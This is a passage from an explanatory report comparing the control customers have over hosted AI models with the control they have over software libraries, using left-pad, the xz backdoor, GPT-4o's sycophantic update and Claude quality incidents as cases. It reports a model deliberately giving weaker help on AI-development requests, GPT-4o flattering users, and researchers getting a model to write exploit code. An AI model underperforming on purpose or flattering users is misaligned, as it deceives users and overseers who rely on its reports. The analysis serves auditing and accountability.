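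Proofs also differ in what they cover. Pogorelec describes FlashProve as proving that a specific model generated a specific reply. Solberg, whose own system, Sable, is a rival, gives a narrower account. By default, a FlashProve proof checks only one token, the model's most likely next token. An optional setting checks every token in a reply, but by a looser standard. FlashProve does not check the random choice of tokens, and it accepts as complete a reply that the vendor has cut short. Sable checks every token, the random choices and where the reply stops, but Solberg recommends it only for open-weight models because it does not hide the weights.

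Both systems also prove the output of a modified model that calculates with whole numbers, because the proofs need exact arithmetic. For Qwen2.5, the most likely next token in Sable's version matched the original's at 86.3 per cent of positions. FlashProve's version disagreed with the original at 6.8 per cent of positions in one set of texts and 9.4 per cent in another. The modified models may be about as capable as the originals. For two newer Qwen models, Sable's versions scored within two percentage points of the originals on tests of general knowledge and arithmetic. But an auditor who had run safety tests on the original would need to repeat them on the modified version. To avoid this, Song proposes proving random samples of the ordinary computation, which gives a weaker guarantee about each answer.

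The software that makes and checks the proofs can have faults. FlashProve's developers proved the security of its protocol in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, but according to Pogorelec, they do not promise that the published paper, the Lean version and the working code match exactly.

At least one company, Attestable, is trying to sell such proofs. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* reports that the company launched in August 2026 with $20 million in funding. Its system handled up to 16,000 tokens at a time, and the company labelled its measurements on a single H100 as alpha results.

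### The same model, but not necessarily a good one

Attestation and proofs of inference establish which model gave an answer, but not that the answer is true or that the model is safe. As in the Juniper example, a matching hash cannot reveal a backdoor that was already in the audited copy, and a proof will confirm only that the backdoored weights produced the harmful answer. A customer who checks the hash can therefore rely on the audit only for what it examined.

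## Depending on a vendor and depending on a library maintainer

An audit is useful to a customer only while the customer is still using the version the auditor examined. Users of a software library can usually decide when to switch versions because they have a copy of the code. Customers of a hosted model don't have a copy, so the vendor mostly decides when they switch.

### A new version of a library

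Suppose the payment machine in a car park uses a free library to work out charges. The operator has pinned version 1.4, which means that a file in the operator's own project names that exact version, often along with its hash. When the library's maintainer publishes version 1.5, nothing happens to the payment machine. The operator can then compare the two versions with a standard tool and find that one line is different:

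version 1.4: charge = min(2 × hours, 18)

version 1.5: charge = min(2 × round_up(hours), 18)

The new version rounds part of an hour up to a full hour. In one of the operator's saved tests, a stay of two and a half hours used to cost £5 and now costs £6. The operator can adopt version 1.5, stay on 1.4, or fork the library, which means taking a copy and maintaining it separately. The fork could include the other improvements in 1.5 without the rounding.

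Pinning works only if the operator does it strictly. Many projects ask for "1.4 or anything newer in the same series", so the next installation would fetch 1.5 automatically once it is released. The library may also depend on other libraries, which need their own pins. A pin only specifies which version to fetch, so somebody still has to have the file.

### A new version of a hosted model

Suppose the operator also uses a hosted model to answer drivers' complaints about fines, and one Monday the model starts cancelling fines it would have upheld the week before. The vendor may have changed the weights, a hidden prompt or filter, the way it routes requests, or the software that runs the model.

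The operator may have received notice of the change. If not, the first sign may be a fall in income from fines, and a small change may go unnoticed. If someone saved the old answers, the operator can compare them with new ones, but cannot see which part of the service changed. The operator can return to the previous week's service only if the vendor still offers it.

Some vendors offer dated snapshots, which are versions of a model whose weights the vendor intends to keep fixed until it retires them. Using a snapshot is similar to pinning a library version, except that the vendor keeps the weights file.

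### Five powers

The table compares what users of four kinds of product can do when the product changes. "Ordinary hosted software" means services such as online payroll or email.

| Power | Library | Open-weight model | Ordinary hosted software | Hosted model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| See a change | Compare the code line by line | Compare hashes, then test behaviour | Read notices, or spot a wrong result | Read notices, or compare many answers |
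| Refuse it | Keep the old version | Keep the old weights | Only if the vendor offers the old version | Stay on a snapshot until the vendor retires it |
| Undo it | Reinstall the old version | Reload the old weights | Ask the vendor | Ask the vendor, or return to a snapshot it still serves |
| Repair a fault oneself | Edit the code | Fine-tune, or add prompts and filters | Work around it | Work around it with prompts |
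| Know that others received the same thing | Compare hashes | Compare hashes | Rarely possible | Rarely possible without attestation |

Users of an open-weight model, like users of a library, can refuse an update or go back to the old version at any time. But they cannot read the weights as they could read source code. A comparison of two checkpoints may show that billions of numbers have changed without showing which changes caused a difference in behaviour. Repair is also less certain. A programmer who finds an unwanted rounding rule in a library can delete it, but fine-tuning a model to correct one behaviour may alter others.

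The last row of the table is easy to overlook. If everyone has the same file, a fault that one person finds or a report that an auditor writes applies to every copy. A vendor, however, can serve customers differently, sometimes without knowing it.

### Left-pad and the missing copy

In 2016 the company npm ran the main public registry of JavaScript packages, from which programmers' tools download libraries automatically. That March it decided to give the messaging company Kik the package name "kik", which belonged to the programmer Azer Koçulu. In response, Koçulu removed 273 packages from the registry, including left-pad, which adds characters to the left of a piece of text until the text reaches a given length, so that "7" can become "007".

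Many thousands of projects depended on left-pad, often indirectly through other packages. According to npm, hundreds of requests a minute began to fail shortly after 2.30 pm Pacific Time on 22 March. Within ten minutes another programmer, Cameron Westland, had published a functionally identical replacement. But npm did not allow anyone to reuse an old version number, so Westland's package was version 1.0.0. One widely used package required exactly version 0.0.3, so its users kept getting errors until npm restored the original from a backup. The disruption lasted two and a half hours.

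In this case a strict pin did harm, because it ruled out a replacement that would have worked. The developers needed the file itself. Anyone who had saved a copy of left-pad 0.0.3 with their project could carry on without downloading it. npm promised to make removing a package harder when other packages would break, and later changed its removal rules.

### How Freund traced the xz backdoor

The attack on xz, a compression library used in most versions of Linux, was far more serious. In 2022 several people, probably using fake accounts, complained that the library's maintainer, Lasse Collin, was too slow and should hand over to someone else. Collin replied that "this is an unpaid hobby project". Russ Cox's *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024) describes how a contributor using the name Jia Tan spent more than two years sending useful changes and became a maintainer. On 24 February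 2024 Jia Tan published version 5.6.0 with a hidden backdoor that would let an attacker run commands on certain Linux machines without logging in.

Jia Tan had signed the release, so anyone who checked the signature would have found it valid. Debian, one of the main versions of Linux, added the release to its development branch two days later.

The engineer Andres Freund noticed the backdoor because it was slow. Freund (2024), in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*, reported that remote logins to a test machine took about 0.8 seconds instead of 0.3, and that a tool for finding memory errors had complained about the library. Freund was not a security researcher, but was able to trace the problem through the files:

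1. The extra time was going into xz's library. Freund first suspected that someone had tampered with Debian's package.
2. The same problem turned out to be in the release that xz's own maintainers had published. It contained a line that was missing from the project's public repository, where the maintainers kept the source code.
3. When someone built the library, this line unpacked a script hidden in files labelled as test data. No test in version 5.6.0 used those files.
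4. The script altered the library, but only under certain conditions. One was that the build was part of making a Debian or Red Hat-style package, which probably made the problem harder for investigators to reproduce.
5. The altered library took over a function that the login program uses when it checks a key.

Debian went back to version 5.4.5 of xz on 28 March, the day before Freund's public report. Arch Linux, another Linux distribution, began building xz from the repository, which had never contained the line that activated the backdoor.

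Collin then reviewed the changes since December 2022 and marked the ones that had prepared or carried the backdoor. The review, published on the project's website, Tukaani, also identifies a single full stop at the start of a line that had sabotaged the detection of a security feature. Collin, who uses the name Larhzu online, records that clean releases came out on 29 May (Larhzu, 2024).

Everyone who investigated had the same files, old and new, and could check everyone else's findings. They didn't need Jia Tan's help.

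### Changes that customers could not trace

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated the GPT-4o model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company had expected a fairly subtle change and did not proactively announce it. Its automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers had thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI's pre-release checks did not include a test for sycophancy.

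By Sunday 27 April the problem was clear. OpenAI edited the system prompt that night to reduce the harm, and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT's users could not restore it themselves, but they didn't have to install anything either, and once OpenAI had finished, they all had the old version back.

A service can get worse even if its weights stay the same. Willison (2024) quoted Jason Clinton of Anthropic, who answered complaints about Claude 3 by saying that the model's file "never changes" and that every server loaded the same one. Unchanged weights would not have protected customers in August and September 2025, when three faults in how Anthropic served its models made some answers worse. The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop* reports that some requests went to the wrong servers, some outputs contained odd characters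 or broken code, and a third fault selected lower-quality responses too often.

Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), an incident log, dates one of the faults from 5 August to 4 September. It affected few requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at first, but its effects grew from 29 August. In the worst hour it affected 16 per cent of requests to the model, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025).

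Customers of the same model also had very different chances of being affected. Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) reports that about 30 per cent of users of its programming tool, Claude Code, during this period had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server. The share of misrouted requests never rose above 0.18 per cent on Amazon's cloud service and was below 0.0004 per cent on Google's.

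Suppose a customer had sent 20 test requests in the worst hour, and that the fault misrouted requests at random. The chance that at least one was misrouted would have been about 97 per cent at a rate of 16 per cent (1 − 0.84²⁰), but only about 4 per cent at Amazon's peak rate of 0.18 per cent (1 − 0.9982²⁰). Two honest testers could therefore have disagreed about whether Claude had a problem. Misrouted requests also did not always get noticeably bad answers.

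Many users suspected that Anthropic was saving money by serving a worse model at busy times. In *Anthropic*, Willison quotes the company's reply that it never reduces quality "due to demand, time of day, or server load". The detailed account of the faults makes the reply believable, but nobody outside the company could check it.

Anthropic had a similar problem in the spring of 2026, this time with changes it had made on purpose. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces a month of complaints to three of them:

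| Change to Claude Code | Date | Effect | Reversed or fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower default for how long the model reasons | 4 March | Faster answers that users found less intelligent | 7 April |
| Clearing old reasoning from sessions left idle for an hour | 26 March | A bug cleared it again at every later turn, so the model became forgetful and repetitive | 10 April |
| An instruction to keep answers short | 16 April | Scores fell by 3 per cent on one of a broader set of tests | 20 April |

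Anthropic had explained the change to the default in a message inside the product. The bug passed several human and automated reviews, and Anthropic's own tests did not at first reproduce the problems users reported. Customers using the same models through the API were not affected. They write their own instructions and choose their own settings, so they control more of the service than people who use a finished product.

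In these cases, as with xz, outsiders noticed the symptoms, and Anthropic credits users' reports both times. But Freund could trace a slow login to the line of code that caused it, while Claude's users could only send in examples and wait for the company to investigate.

In June 2026 Anthropic also limited a model without telling users when the limit applied. Claude Fable 5 would deliberately give weaker help when it detected requests about developing advanced AI models. A user who got a poor answer could not tell whether the limit was the cause. Anthropic had disclosed the limit in one paragraph of a 319-page document, and Fortune (2026) reports that researchers and developers objected within hours of the model's release.

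Anthropic's reason for hiding the safeguard was that people can probe a visible one for weaknesses, so a visible one has to be sturdier and broader, and would block more harmless requests. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reports that Anthropic reversed the policy and apologised two days after the release. From then on, it would visibly redirect such requests to an older model, Opus 4.8.

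### Withdrawals

A vendor can also stop serving a model. In March 2023 OpenAI gave users three days' notice that it would shut down Codex, a model for writing computer code. Researchers had published results that nobody could repeat without Codex. After researchers protested, OpenAI let them keep using the model, but the company could have refused.

Customers of Claude Fable 5 and its less restricted counterpart, Mythos 5, lost access without notice. On Friday 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released the models, the US Commerce Department used export controls to bar the company from giving any foreign national access. The order covered foreigners inside the United States as well as abroad (Kahn, 2026). It took effect immediately, and Anthropic says in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it suspended both models for everyone because it could not check users' nationality in real time.

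The government had acted on a report from Amazon researchers, who had got Fable to identify some software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic found that several weaker models could do the same. Even if the order was an overreaction, customers had to wait while the company and the government settled the dispute. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable came back the next day, 19 days after it had become unavailable. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, calls the result a "fragile truce".

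When Fable came back, Anthropic had added a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. It blocked the method in Amazon's report more than 99 per cent of the time, but it also flagged more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging, and those now went to Opus 4.8. Anyone who had tested Fable on coding tasks in its first three days would have needed to test it again.

Later changes can go in the customer's favour. Anthropic has since rewritten the rules of Fable's biology classifier to let through more harmless requests. Even so, an auditor who had measured how often Fable refused biology questions could no longer rely on the old figure.

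A similar order could have made it illegal to share an open-weight model, or deterred companies from using it, but copies that people had already downloaded would have kept working.

### Do library users really have more control?

Few people who depend on a library read its code, and the xz attack shows that they can expect little from those who do. No reviewer spotted the backdoor in the 33 days between its release and Debian's return to the old version. Freund found it because of a half-second delay, which a more careful attacker might have avoided.

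But users of a library can benefit from its openness without reading the code themselves, as long as somebody reads it, or notices a symptom and can trace it to its cause. This is a much weaker requirement, but it can still go unmet for a long time, as it did with Heartbleed, which lasted two years.

Automatic updates are a bigger problem for the contrast between vendors and library maintainers. Until something breaks, a developer whose project always installs the newest version of everything is in much the same position as the customer of a hosted service. The developer can then go back to an earlier version, as Debian did, but that doesn't undo damage already done, such as stolen passwords.

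Being able to refuse an update helps only users who keep deciding which updates to refuse, because updating slowly is not always safer. Someone who had pinned a version of OpenSSL with the Heartbleed flaw kept the flaw until they changed the pin, even after a fixed version came out. Slow adoption did help with xz, because the backdoored versions had reached mostly pre-release versions of Linux when Freund reported the backdoor.

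Vendors also have paid staff and contractual obligations. Most free libraries come with a licence that disclaims any warranty, and Collin owed nothing to the companies that relied on xz. A vendor can also repair a fault for everyone at once, as OpenAI did when it restored GPT-4o in about a day. After Heartbleed, the operators of hundreds of thousands of servers had to install the repair themselves, and some took much longer than others.

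Depending on a vendor is a good choice for many customers. A small business with no programmers has little use for the right to fork a library, and may reasonably prefer a service that someone else maintains. But it gives up the ability to protect itself when the vendor is slow, mistaken or under orders.

### When a change counts as a fault

Companies were changing hosted software while customers were using it long before they sold access to large AI models. Email providers redesign inboxes and payroll services update their calculations, usually without asking customers. Someone might therefore think that hosted models raise no new issues.

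Unlike a language model, ordinary software usually has a job that the vendor and the customer can both state exactly. If a payroll service deducts £410 in tax when the law requires £400, the customer can show the error with one payslip. Left-pad's job was so easy to state that a stranger could replace the library in ten minutes. Nobody could write a functionally identical replacement for a retired language model, because no one has a full statement of what it did.

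For example, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning level after its tests found that this made most answers slightly less intelligent but significantly faster, which the company considered an improvement. It called the change "the wrong tradeoff" only after users said they preferred better answers. No specification established whether the change was an improvement. Similarly, when Fable's new classifier blocks a harmless debugging request, the programmer loses something useful, but Anthropic accepts such mistakes for the sake of safety.

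Vendors publish partial specifications. OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, discouraged sycophancy before the April update, and OpenAI cited it when admitting that the update was a mistake. This gave critics a standard to hold the company to. But the Spec does not define how much agreement makes an answer faulty, so it would not settle a dispute about a slightly more flattering model. The customer would also need many answers to show that the model's behavior had changed.

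Ordinary software can have vague requirements too, such as "show me relevant search results", and some uses of a language model are easy to specify, such as extracting dates from invoices. The difference is therefore one of degree, and it is largest for the open-ended work that people most often buy large models to do.

### Snapshots and retirement dates

A customer who wants a hosted model to stay the same should start by asking for a dated snapshot. The table gives the terms that OpenAI and Anthropic's *Model deprecations* listed in late 2026.

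| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum notice of retirement | Six months for generally available models, three for specialised variants, possibly two weeks for previews | 60 days for publicly released models |
| A recent example | GPT-5 of August 2025: notice on 11 June 2026, shutdown on 11 December | Claude Sonnet 4.5 of September 2025: notice on 30 September 2026, retirement on 30 November |
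| Dates known further ahead | The model's listing may include a shutdown date | A date before which Anthropic does not expect to retire the model, such as 9 June 2027 for Fable 5 |
| After retirement | Some developers may be able to buy dedicated capacity | Requests fail, though Anthropic keeps the weights |

OpenAI makes an exception to its general notice rule when safety or compliance concerns require a faster timeline. It has also given shorter notice than the rule would suggest without stating a reason. On 14 October 2026, it announced that it would shut down GPT-4.1, a generally available model, three months later, on 14 January 2027. When OpenAI shuts down a model, customers who have fine-tuned it lose their versions too.

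The dates can also depend on where a customer buys access. Amazon Bedrock and Google's managed version of Claude have their own retirement dates, so the same snapshot may last longer on one platform than another. Anthropic advises customers on any cloud platform to check the dates that apply to them rather than wait for an email.

A snapshot keeps a model's weights the same, but the service that runs them can still change. A snapshot would not have protected customers from misrouted requests in 2025, or from the loss of Fable. The interface can also change. The version of Anthropic's API dated 21 October 2026 rejects any request that sets the temperature, so a customer who moved to it would have had to rewrite programs that used this setting.

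Once a vendor retires a snapshot, outsiders can no longer repeat an audit of it or investigate a fault discovered later. Anthropic acknowledges in *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* that retiring models limits research. The company has promised to preserve the weights and hopes to make old models available again, but it hasn't set a date.

### Tests, contracts and other suppliers

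Regression tests are saved tests that a customer reruns after a change. For a hosted model, they might consist of a few hundred real requests and a rule for judging the answers. Both vendors advise customers to test a replacement model before switching to it. Running the same tests every day can also catch unannounced changes, but this requires the same precautions against false alarms as other tests for drift.

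Small changes are expensive to catch. Suppose a model gets 80 per cent of a customer's coding tasks right and an update lowers this to 77 per cent. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the fall, with a 5 per cent false-alarm rate, the customer would need to give each version about 2,900 tasks:

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.77 × 0.23) ÷ 0.03² ≈ 2,900

The values 1.96 and 0.84 are standard for that false-alarm rate and chance of detection. Giving both versions the same tasks and comparing the results in pairs can reduce the number of tasks needed. Even so, a customer with 200 saved tasks would probably miss a change of this size.

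Customers should keep these tests on their own machines. OpenAI offered a tool for storing and running them, but in June 2026 it announced that it would shut the tool down on 30 November and directed users to another product.

A large customer may be able to negotiate a contract that requires the vendor to keep one version available for a fixed period and to give notice of changes to prompts, filters and routing as well as weights. The contract could also let the customer leave without penalty if the vendor breaks these terms. The customer would still need evidence that something had changed, which may require drift tests or attestation. The remedy for a breach would usually be money or the right to leave, neither of which restores the old model. A contract also cannot oblige a vendor to defy a government order. After Fable's suspension, the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic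 Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised developers and their customers to consider whether they needed ways to check users' nationality.

A second supplier reduces the harm from a sudden withdrawal, but only if it supplies a different model. Buying Fable through another company's cloud would not have helped in June 2026. The second model will respond differently to the same prompts, so the customer needs to adapt and test them in advance. An audit of the first model also gives no assurance about the second.

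A copy of an open-weight model is the most dependable protection against unwanted change. The customer should record its hash and keep the serving software, settings and prompts with the weights. No vendor can then retire the model or reroute requests to a different one, and an auditor can examine the same model years later.

The customer also takes on the vendor's work. It has to pay for the chips, repair the serving software and add filters when people discover new ways to misuse the model. If the customer finds a fault in the weights, it can fine-tune or replace the model, but will probably not be able to find the cause as Freund did. The customer may also have to run a model it would not have chosen, since the developers of many of the most capable models do not release the weights.
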